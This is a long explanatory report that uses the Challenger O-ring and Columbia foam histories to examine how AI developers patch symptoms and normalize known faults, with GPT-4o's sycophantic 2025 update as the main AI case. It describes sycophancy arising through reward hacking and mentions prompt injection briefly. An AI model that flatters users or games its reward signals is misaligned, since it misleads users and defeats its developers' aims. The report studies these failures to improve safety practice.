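# Symptom patching and normalization of deviance in organizational responses to AI failures

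## What the two terms mean and where an AI failure can be fixed

When an AI system misbehaves, its developer can suppress the behavior or change whatever produced it. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, the developer can patch the problem by adding a standing instruction to stop, or repair it by finding and changing the part of the training that rewarded flattery. Users may see no difference at first. The difference tends to appear later, when the instruction has little effect in some conversation or a colleague rewrites it for an unrelated reason.

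A symptom patch is a change that suppresses a visible failure without fixing its cause. It is often the right emergency measure. If a model is encouraging distressed people to act on impulse, an instruction that reduces the harm tonight is better than a retrained model next month. Symptom patching becomes a problem when people stop looking for the cause because the patch is in place.

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable. She developed it while studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

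Symptom patching can lead to normalization of deviance when a patch seems to work. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, describes engineers who found unexpected damage after one flight and less damage, or none, after the next. The better flight convinced them that they had fixed the problem and understood it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* similarly says that the repeated fixes "seemed to work" because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to view the fault as an acceptable risk. A developer who changes a chatbot's instructions and then gets no complaints for a week may draw the same conclusion. The developer knows only that the complaints have stopped, but their absence now counts as evidence that the problem is tolerable, and the next person to ask for a proper investigation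 has to argue against that evidence.

### What Vaughan meant by "normalized"

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, used "normalization of deviance" more narrowly than popular usage does, to describe a process in official decisions. A group of engineers and managers finds evidence that a design is not performing as predicted and at first treats it as a signal of potential danger. They then analyze the evidence and, based on that analysis, reclassify it as acceptable. At NASA the evidence was damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, where the engineers had expected none. Vaughan regarded the first acceptance as the critical one because it served as the precedent for judging later flights. Each later decision looked correct and fairly ordinary on its own, and the people making them could not see until afterwards that the decisions together led in one direction.

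In Vaughan's account, normalization of deviance doesn't require anyone to break a rule. She told Columbia Magazine that she went to the archives expecting misconduct. She found that NASA managers had followed every launch decision rule throughout the boosters' history, including on the night before the Challenger launch, and she described what happened in those years as "conformity".

Normalization of deviance also doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Vaughan wrote in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the faults behind both accidents. But senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis, so the organization's structure kept them from seeing how serious the faults were, an effect she calls structural secrecy. The shared judgment about safety shifted, and in the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018) she described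 that judgment as a cultural belief in acceptable risk, which formed in the working group under pressure from the agency's wider culture of production.

Popular definitions usually omit this. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) illustrates the term with a driver who checks messages at the wheel and, since nothing bad happens, starts to think it is safe. That driver is alone and is doing something drivers know they should not do. An audit of rule-following would catch the habit, but it would have found NASA's launch decisions compliant. The boundary is not sharp, since Vaughan has also applied the concept to doping in athletics and to Enron. Her cases are alike in how insiders see the behavior. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as saying that behavior outsiders see as deviant can become "normal and acceptable to people inside the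 organisation".

An AI company may follow its release procedure exactly and talk openly about its failures, and still be normalizing them. Checking whether it kept its rules is therefore not enough to rule this out. Someone judging the company also has to compare what it once expected of its models with what it now accepts, and ask what evidence justified each change.

"Normalization of deviance" has another use in AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay of the same title by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger applies the term to companies that let a model's output trigger consequential actions with less and less human checking, because "it worked last time". He thinks the danger is especially acute with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and he accuses companies of mistaking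 the absence of a successful attack for robust security. This reasoning is much like the reasoning Vaughan described, but Rehberger is writing about growing reliance on unreliable outputs. This report uses the term only for how an organization handles a fault it has already found.

### How a chatbot is built, and where a developer can change it

A deployed chatbot is a trained model with a good deal of ordinary software around it. In initial training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using examples and reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company begins post-training by training the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model respond to prompts, rates the responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated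 responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores that make some responses more likely and others less. Different signals may represent correctness, safety, or whether users pressed the thumbs-up button. The choice and weighting of signals shape the model's behavior, and OpenAI concedes that every signal "has its quirks". A score only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, and it can arise through reward hacking when people rate agreement highly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, as an instance of reward hacking. The training cause of a model's behavior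 is the data, reward signal or combination of training changes that produced it.

The developer gives the finished model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the developer can change without retraining. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Product limits determine which tools the model can use, who has access, and which actions need a person's approval. The developer also monitors logs, complaints, and automated checks to detect problems, but monitoring alone doesn't correct them.

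The developer also runs tests before a release. A launch-blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops the release. Other tests only produce a number for someone to monitor. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, and that it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

A developer can therefore respond to a failure at several points. The table lists them roughly from the quickest to the deepest, though a filter that needs its own trained classifier can take longer than a rollback, which replaces a deployed model with an earlier version.

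| Where the developer acts | What changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Product limits | Access, tools, or the need for a person's approval | The model and its tendency |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | The model, whose tendency may show where the instructions have little effect |
| Filters | Which requests get in and which answers get out | The model, which still produces what the filter catches |
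| Rollback | The version in service | The training recipe behind the withdrawn version |
| Added post-training | Behavior in situations like the new examples | The rewards and data that taught the old behavior |
| Changed rewards or post-training data | What post-training teaches | Whatever the model took from initial training |
| Initial training | The text from which the model first learns | The later stages, which can bring the fault in again |

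The difference in speed between the upper and lower rows is a large part of why symptom patching is tempting. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. Changing the training takes longer and may disrupt behavior that was fine before.

Rollback is harder to classify than the other responses in the table. It does more than hide a symptom, because it takes the faulty model out of service along with the cause of the fault. But if the developer builds the next update the same way, the fault can return. A fault that appears or returns when a system is updated is called a regression. None of the responses in the table changes the tests or the release decision that let the fault through, so the organization has to fix those separately.

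In practice, developers act at several points at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, announced refined training techniques, revised system prompts and more guardrails, in addition to the rollback. Combining these changes is sensible, but it makes it difficult for outsiders to tell which one corrected the behavior or whether the cause is gone.

Whether a change is a symptom patch depends on where the failure comes from, not on how deep the change goes. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, argues that most failures of deployed AI start in the software around the model, such as a stale data feed or logic that sends requests to the wrong model version. He offers no count to support "most", but his examples illustrate the point. If a broken data feed is corrupting the model's inputs, retraining the model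 is a symptom patch, however expensive it is, and fixing the feed is the repair.

### Two expectations about small failures

An anomaly is behavior that is unexpected under the design or specification, whether or not it causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Closure is the formal decision that a reported problem needs no further action. A recurrence control is a change shown to stop a problem from happening again, as distinct from repairing the damage it did. An organization can close an incident after repairing the damage and publishing an apology, without putting a recurrence control in place.

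Anomalies have many chances to arise in AI development because any model update can cause a regression. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, often combining many separately tested adjustments into a single model. Many regressions do little harm, and the central question in this subject is whether that is good news.

Small failures might be very good news, because they could give developers practice in finding and fixing causes before a failure does serious damage. The UK Health and Safety Executive takes this view of near misses in industry. Its guide to accident investigation, which the software engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses in Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), describes investigating near misses as just as useful as investigating accidents and "very much easier". Chatbots look well suited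 to this kind of learning. NASA's engineers had no live readings from the O-rings and had to wait for the vehicle to come back before they could learn anything, whereas a model's developer can run the same prompt a thousand times and vary one thing at a time. OpenAI wrote that real-world use "helps us spot problems" when issues are subtle or emerging. If this view is right, a developer with a long history of small failures should find the cause of each new one faster, and the tests it wrote after one failure should catch the next before release.

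A long run of small failures could also teach a developer to rely on patches. An organization learns from what it did about a failure and what happened next, so if it made a quick patch and heard nothing more, it has practiced patching. Vaughan wrote in *System Effects* that a first decision sets a precedent when success follows it, or merely no obvious failure. An edited prompt works by morning, while retraining costs far more and promises no visible improvement, so after enough rounds people may stop proposing it. The developer would then be quicker to suppress symptoms and more confident in doing so, but the causes would remain when its models take on riskier work.

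NASA's record partly supports both expectations. According to Vaughan, the agency always halted flights to permanently fix any fault that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. It did not do a thorough hazard analysis of ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An organization can therefore be good at repairing faults that look dangerous and still patch the rest, which include most small failures. However, an AI developer can trace a small failure without grounding a fleet. To tell which expectation fits a developer, one could check whether its later fixes reach further down the table than its earlier ones, whether the same kind of fault returns, and whether its threshold for concern has shifted without new evidence to justify it.

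### The dispute over "root cause"

The contrast between patch and repair is close to a distinction the Health and Safety Executive's guide makes between kinds of cause. The immediate cause is the most obvious reason an event happened. Underlying causes lie in the system or organization, and root causes are the initiating failings that lead to all the others. The guide compares root causes to the roots of weeds, because weeds grow back if the gardener cuts only the foliage.

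Resilience engineers, who study how complex systems keep working despite their faults, think it is a mistake to look for a single root cause. Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" because overt failure requires multiple faults. John Allspaw, in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), adopts Cook's alternative, that an accident has several causes, each of them necessary but sufficient only together. *STELLA* (2020), a summary of a workshop report on software anomalies, found that all the cases arose from unanticipated interactions between components and that none had a single root cause. Hochstein argues that eliminating one unlucky combination of faults gains little, because a complex system contains many hidden faults and the next incident will probably come from a different combination.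 Changing a component may also create new interactions. He would rather investigators studied how people and systems normally cope with faults, and why they failed to cope this time.

Some of this applies to language models. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model more sycophantic, so it would be odd to call any one of them the root cause.

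Still, the critics' formula leaves room for repair. If every contributor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that particular incident. The distinction between patch and repair still holds because the two differ in reach, even though a missing filter and a badly weighted reward both count as contributors. A filter stops certain outputs at one point, while a badly weighted reward shapes the model's behavior everywhere, including in situations nobody has tested.

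"Cause" here means a contributor whose removal would have prevented or clearly weakened the failure, and that would keep producing failures of the same kind if left alone. A failure may have several causes, and they may do harm only in combination. Surfing Complexity's *Component defects* (2025) notes that resilience engineers use "contributor" for what root-cause analysts call a "cause", and readers who prefer "contributor" can substitute it throughout.

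## Deciding to keep operating with a known fault: the Challenger O-rings

An organization that finds a fault usually has to decide whether to keep operating before it knows the cause. NASA faced that decision repeatedly over the joints in its booster rockets between 1977 and January 1986, and each time it kept flying. The record is unusually full because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers) collected the memos, test results and review charts and questioned many of the people involved. Most of the history below comes from *An Accident Rooted in History*, the chapter of the commission's 1986 report that follows the joint from its design to the loss of Challenger.

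### The joint, its rings and its putty

Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol made them in Utah and sent them by rail in segments to Florida, where workers connected the segments at "field joints". At each field joint, a tongue (the tang) on the upper segment's rim slotted into a groove (the clevis) on the lower segment's rim. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint, one behind the other. The nozzle also had a joint with O-rings. A field joint failed on Challenger, but much of the damage that had worried engineers beforehand was in nozzle joints.

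The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. Workers packed asbestos-filled putty into the space between the rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the putty towards the rings and compress the air in front of it, which would force the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the gap in the same way. Columbia Magazine describes the putty as something engineers added to solve the O-ring problem, but according to the Commission, it was in the joint from the start.

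Thiokol had borrowed the design from the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket with a single O-ring in each joint, and added a second ring. This seemed like a clear improvement, and it gave workers a simple way to check for leaks after assembly, by forcing air into the space between the rings. But two rings needed a longer tang, which bent more easily under pressure.

### From the 1977 test to the first damaged ring

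In September 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary ring, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would close it. Engineers called this movement joint rotation. It was a problem for the backup ring in particular, because an opening joint loosens both rings at once.

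Thiokol's reply sounded reasonable. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the company had pressurized the same case and rings 20 times, and the rings leaked only in the last few cycles. Thiokol concluded that the repeated cycles had worn them out. It argued that a real motor fires only once and that thin metal shims would keep the joint tight. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought the design itself was wrong. He called leaving it unchanged "unacceptable", and in January 1978 he drafted a memo, which his superior signed, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In 1979 he took the data to two O-ring manufacturers, who also thought the joint required the ring to do more than its makers had intended.

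Thiokol had fired seven full-scale motors without a leak by 1980, and Marshall's managers said after the accident that these results had outweighed the bad ones from parts of the pressure tests. When a committee reviewing the Shuttle's fitness to fly asked for more full-scale tests in 1980, including firings at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit, NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were enough. That November, NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, but wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

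In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA repeated from then on. Engineers received a signal of potential danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each decision set the standard for the next. Once NASA had accepted a joint that opened a little, engineers judged the next finding against that joint without having to ask again why it opened.

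The first in-flight damage occurred on the second Shuttle mission, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch. This was the deepest erosion NASA would ever find in a field joint on a recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had focused the gas into a jet, and it began testing how workers applied the putty. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the third flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. The third and fifth flights showed no damage, and the fourth flight's boosters sank and could not be inspected. Damage followed by flights without any is what Vaughan calls a mixed signal, and it would have been easy to read as a problem that was going away.

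In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall finally accepted Ray's point and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA required redundancy in such a part, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved, later testified that he had assumed the secondary ring would still work unless the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Some documents tracking the erosion still carried the old classification long afterwards. The formal standard had become stricter, but most of the people applying it had not changed their view of the joint.

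### How much erosion was acceptable

In February 1984, shuttle mission 41-B returned with O-ring erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and the engineers had to say how much erosion the joint could tolerate. They calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inch had held at 3,000 pounds per square inch, well above the pressure in a motor. Because the calculated maximum was smaller than the loss tested, Marshall recorded that the erosion was no obstacle to future launches. NASA headquarters approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

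| Depth in inches | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 0.053 | Deepest erosion found on a primary ring in a field joint, November 1981 |
| 0.070 | A later, revised prediction of the maximum |
| 0.090 | Predicted maximum erosion used in the 1984 reviews |
| 0.095 | Material missing from a ring that still sealed in the laboratory |
| 0.125 | A deeper cut, which also sealed in a test |
| 0.171 | Erosion found on a nozzle-joint primary ring after mission 51-B, 1985 |

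Supporting a worst-case prediction with a test beyond it is a reasonable form of argument, but here the test exceeded the predicted 0.090 inch of erosion by only 0.005 inch, or between 5 and 6 percent. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, examined the formula behind the erosion model in his appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Engineers had fitted the formula to data on a similar material, and some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value. This scatter alone made it reasonable to expect erosion of twice the predicted depth, or 0.180 inch, which is far more than the laboratory ring had lost.

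The next warning came in January 1985, when mission 51-C flew with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature yet. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Engineers called gas passing a ring "blow-by", and it worried them more than a jet because it wears the ring away while the ring is still moving into place. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made blow-by more likely. It also pointed out that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and it judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Vaughan calls a signal weak when it falls outside the accepted range but in circumstances so unusual that nobody expects them again, and the cold flight fits that description well. Thiokol's analysis went to one review at Marshall as an 18-page briefing, but by the top-level review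 it was a single page that didn't mention temperature.

In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from mission 51-B, flown that April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed, and the gas had then eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the predicted maximum of 0.090 inch assumed that the primary ring sealed. This ring had probably never been capable of sealing, he said, and the putty had hidden the leak during the check after assembly. He may well have been right, but his explanationTreated the worst result as a case the model did not cover, and it was reassuring only if the other primary rings would reliably seal. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed analysis of the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint.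 He answered that the field joints had already been getting a stronger leak check, which would have exposed a bad ring.

The Commission's list of anomalies shows O-ring erosion, blow-by or signs of heat on eight of the nine missions NASA flew in 1985. Vaughan calls such signals routine, and she found that their frequency reassured people because a repeating pattern suggested that the machine was behaving as predicted.

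Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion on flight 51-C had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in an experiment the ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that this misused the term. Engineers give a bridge a safety factor so that it can carry unexpected loads or tolerate flawed material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry without cracking, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were never supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. Without knowing why the damage varied so much, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

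The margin also depended on who calculated it. Mulloy told the Commission that it was about two and a half, because a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing and the erosion seen in 1981 was 0.053 inch. A Commission staff member reminded him that the flight reviews had compared 0.095 inch with 0.090, a ratio of about 1.06. A margin against damage can be meaningful if engineers know how fast the damage grows. Feynman allowed that a similar argument about cracked turbine blades in the main engines might be true, but engineers did not know how fast the damage to the O-rings would grow.

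### The leak check that made holes in the putty

The leak check done after assembly seemed to offer some protection. Workers pumped air into the space between the two rings and watched whether the pressure held. But at low pressure the putty could hold the air by itself, so a joint with a bad primary ring might pass. NASA therefore raised the pressure so that the air would break through the putty and test the ring. In the field joints, the test pressure rose from 50 pounds per square inch to 100, and then to 200 in early 1984. In the nozzle joints, it rose to 100 in late 1983 and to 200 during 1985.

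The air that broke through left holes in the putty that hot gas could come back through at ignition, in a narrow jet aimed at the ring. The nozzle joint had an O-ring anomaly on 12 percent of flights before the increase in nozzle pressure, 56 percent at 100 pounds, and 88 percent at 200 pounds. Anomalies in the field joints also became more common. The Commission's list shows them on one of the first nine missions and on six of the fifteen that followed the change to 200 pounds, although the text of its report puts the later share at over half.

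Each of the nozzle percentages is based on only eight or nine flights, and NASA had switched to a different brand of putty in mid-1983, so the counts alone don't show what caused the rise. The engineers had better evidence from an April 1984 review of the history by Brian Russell of Thiokol. He concluded that the putty and its application were not at fault, but that the higher test pressure might be increasing erosion. Witnesses from both organizations later agreed that they had known this. When asked, Mulloy said it concerned him that his leak check could cause his main problem.

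NASA kept the higher test pressure because a weaker check might pass a joint whose primary ring could not seal, which Mulloy thought had happened on 51-B. The higher pressure reduced that risk, but NASA's own engineers thought the check was damaging the seals, and nobody had worked out which effect was larger. Marshall had asked Thiokol in December 1983 for data on how the test pressure affected the putty, and in March 1985 its engineers were still complaining that they had none. Even so, in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters that it was safe to continue flying as long as every joint passed a leak check at 200 pounds and met conditions on cleanliness and fit.

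A check like this also makes the record harder to interpret. As erosion became more common, reviewers could not easily tell whether it came from a deteriorating design or from the test itself, and they still counted a passed test in favor of the flight.

### A launch constraint that stopped no launches

After the discovery on 51-B, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the nozzle-joint problem. Under Marshall's written rule from 1980, every open problem in the most serious categories was a launch constraint until engineers resolved it. The rule defined resolution as "recurrence control established and its implementation effectivity determined". In aerospace, effectivity means which vehicles a change applies to. The only alternative to resolving a problem was to have a good enough reason, such as a different configuration, to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly.

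This is a good, demanding standard that neither an explanation of the last failure nor a plan to fix it would satisfy. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He had an argument under the alternative, since the bad nozzle joint had passed a leak check at 100 pounds and later ones would have to pass at 200. But despite the new check, nozzle rings eroded on four of those six flights, and gas got past a nozzle joint's primary ring again in November 1985 and January 1986.

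Mulloy and Russell also understood the term "constraint" differently. Mulloy thought it required presenting the data at the next flight review and showing that the latest damage was within past experience. Russell thought it barred any launch until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, and he testified that he had not known this constraint existed. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission's chapter on the decision to launch, found that the officials at the top two levels of the Shuttle program had not known of the constraint, the reason for it, or the six waivers. Marshall put no equivalent constraint on the field joint.

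Meanwhile, in August 1985, Thiokol set up a task force to find a repair and gave NASA 43 design concepts for the field joint. Thiokol's supervisor of structures recommended thicker shims and larger O-rings as quick ways to reduce the risk, because some of the better solutions would take several years. Interim measures would have been reasonable if work on the repair had been progressing, but in October two of the engineers involved complained to management about delays, and one of them, Robert Ebeling, began his report with "HELP!"

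In December, Marshall asked its contractor to close problems open for more than six months. Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems. On December 10, Thiokol's project director, Allan McDonald, sent the request to Marshall but noted that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. Marshall's staff entered "contractor closure received" on December 18, and on January 23, five days before Challenger flew, they entered "problem is considered closed". When Rogers asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

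Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that the entries were a mistake. They said they had rejected Thiokol's request and that the tracking system's staff had entered the closure while the letter was still under review. Even if this is correct, the entry affected Challenger's flight reviews, because the quality representative was supposed to remind everyone of open problems and the system listed this one as closed.

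### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, with overnight temperatures forecast in the low twenties, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. On a teleconference that evening, NASA officials disputed their evidence, noting that the October 1985 flight had also shown blow-by at 75 degrees. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes in private, then returned about half an hour later and recommended launching.

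Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, said afterwards that at the meeting he had been expected to prove it was unsafe. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, explained his own change of mind in much the same way. At earlier reviews he had always had to show that the boosters were ready, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Feynman suggested to Boisjoly that no honest engineer could have proved that. Five of the joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

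The charts available that night made a weak case for a link between cold and O-ring damage that turned out to be real. The participants compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, which had occurred at both ends of the range. The Commission included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63 degrees or below had field-joint damage, while only three of the twenty at 66 or above did. The leak check doesn't account for the difference, because among the fifteen missions whose field joints NASA had checked at 200 pounds, all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's view that a full chart would probably have changed the decision, but adds that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had in one place at the time.

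### What 24 safe flights could prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successes is the argument most people use when they want to keep operating. It can be tested against a plausible failure rate from Feynman's appendix. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. After allowing for the early troubles of new designs, Feynman suggested a rate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. A Shuttle carried two boosters, so the risk per flight would be about 1 in 25. NASA's management claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

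If each flight has a 1 in 25 chance of disaster and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (24/25)^24, or about 0.38. A program that dangerous would therefore have a perfect record after 24 flights more than a third of the time. The perfect record is more likely under management's figure than under Feynman's, but by a factor of less than three (1/0.38), which is weak evidence for a claim that the Shuttle was 4,000 times safer.

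The calculation also works in reverse. To find the highest risk that 24 successes leave open at 95 percent confidence, one looks for the risk p at which 24 straight successes would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

NASA's flight record could not rule out a risk as high as nearly 12 percent per flight. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the risk is 3 divided by the number of successful flights. By that rule, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

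A chatbot may have that many conversations in a day, so its developer can learn far more from success than NASA could. But the formula works only if someone has checked that each conversation went well, and a lack of complaints doesn't establish that. The risk must also stay constant. The Commission put Challenger's joint temperature at launch at 31 degrees, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the 24 successes were even weaker evidence about the risk that morning than the calculation suggests.

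NASA's flight record also contained more information about risk than the count of disasters. Feynman argued that if the true risk was not tiny, flights would show problems and near failures from which NASA could reasonably estimate it. Seven of the 24 missions had come back with damaged or heated rings in the field joints, and treating those flights only as successes discarded that information.

### Bad decisions, or decisions by the rules

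The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed and that poor communication was largely to blame. The officials who gave final approval did not know the recent history of the joint or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally, and it found that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

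According to Aerossurance, Vaughan closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations and found that managers had in fact followed the rules. For example, the commissioners had thought that "waiving" a requirement meant ignoring it, but a waiver was a formal procedure. She also rejected Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because the engineers had analyzed the damage and believed that flying was safe. In her view, the Commission put too much blame on individual managers and too little on the organization around them, including its production pressure and structural secrecy. *The Challenger Accident* goes further in defending the managers, arguing that the Commission oversimplified events and that Marshall's staff had studied the joints, judged them safe and reported this to their superiors. That account relies heavily on testimony from people who had their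 own decisions to defend.

A good deal of evidence supports putting more weight on managerial pressure. Boisjoly testified that he felt management was under a lot of pressure to launch, and that Jerald Mason, a senior vice president at Thiokol, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason himself said that NASA's objections had made little difference to him. Aerossurance adds that McDonald's memoir describes untruthful behavior by some NASA and Thiokol staff, though nobody ever proved that the White House or NASA headquarters had pushed for the launch. Compliance was also incomplete. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the Commission found that officials at that level had not known of this one.

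Vaughan's account is the better explanation of the years from 1977 to 1984, when well-informed people reviewed the evidence openly and kept accepting a little more risk. It is less convincing about the last six months. By then several engineers had said plainly that the seals might fail, and what happened to their warnings depended a lot on who had authority over whom. A reviewer therefore has to check whether warnings failed to reach senior managers, as well as whether the limit on acceptable risk has gradually loosened.

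### What to ask before agreeing to continue

These questions apply to an AI model with a known fault as much as to a rocket, and a reviewer should ask them before hearing how well the last few weeks have gone.

- What did the design or specification originally predict? The comparison should be with that prediction, because last month's accepted limit may already include the fault.
- Can anyone explain why the fault is sometimes mild and sometimes severe? If not, the worst case so far is a poor guide to the worst case possible.
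- What result would make the organization stop, and who wrote it down before the results came in? Explaining away 0.171 inch would have been harder if someone had agreed beforehand that anything above 0.090 would ground the fleet.
- Will the next period of operation resemble the last one? New users, tools or conditions reduce what past success is worth.
- Do the data include the cases where nothing went wrong, and has anyone checked that nothing did?
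- Could the safeguard or the test be making the fault worse?
- If someone has waived a rule, who else knows, and when does the waiver run out? A waiver that people renew for every launch has become the rule.
- Does the person who wants to stop have to prove danger, or does the person who wants to continue have to show that it is safe? If the answer has changed since the last review, the reviewer should find out who changed it.

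## Closing an incident report: the foam strikes before Columbia

Marshall's managers said that the entry closing the O-ring problem five days before Challenger flew was a mistake, but NASA deliberately closed reports of foam falling from the Shuttle's external tank. From 1983 on, reviewers accepted a reason why a foam problem needed no further action and closed the report, and foam kept falling. On January 16, 2003, a large piece struck the left wing of the Shuttle Columbia during launch. Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA handled each earlier foam loss, and most of the history below comes from it.

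### A tank that should have shed nothing

The tank held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the outside and could have broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. Machines sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. Workers built up thicker foam by hand over some fittings and formed it into two ramps at the bipod, the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter.

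NASA's specification allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone, on the pad or during ascent, apart from material that heating normally wears away. Because the designers assumed the tank would meet this specification, they required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. Once foam began hitting the orbiter, NASA needed to stop the foam or toughen the shield, and in the Board's judgment it never managed either.

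After the Shuttle's first flight, in April 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known how much debris to expect. By 2003 the Shuttle had flown 113 missions, and foam came off on 65 of the 79 for which NASA had images. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 divots in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across, and no mission ever met the debris requirement. The left bipod ramp, which shed some of the largest pieces, lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images to tell.

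The Shuttle program was open about the foam strikes. In 1986 its manager, Arnold Aldrich, cited them to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk.

### How NASA closed each loss

NASA's formal category for a serious problem on a mission was the In-Flight Anomaly. Before the next launch, a named part of the organization had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Like the launch constraint on the O-rings, this was a demanding rule, but its force depended on what reviewers would accept as a resolution. The table lists the six bipod losses before Columbia's last flight, which was STS-107. ("STS" is NASA's prefix for Shuttle missions, and the numbers don't always follow the order of flight.)

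| Mission | Foam missing at the left ramp | What NASA did with the report |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Closed it after repairing the orbiter's tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a larger divot that reached into the ramp | Closed it on a theory of trapped gas, and added vent holes |
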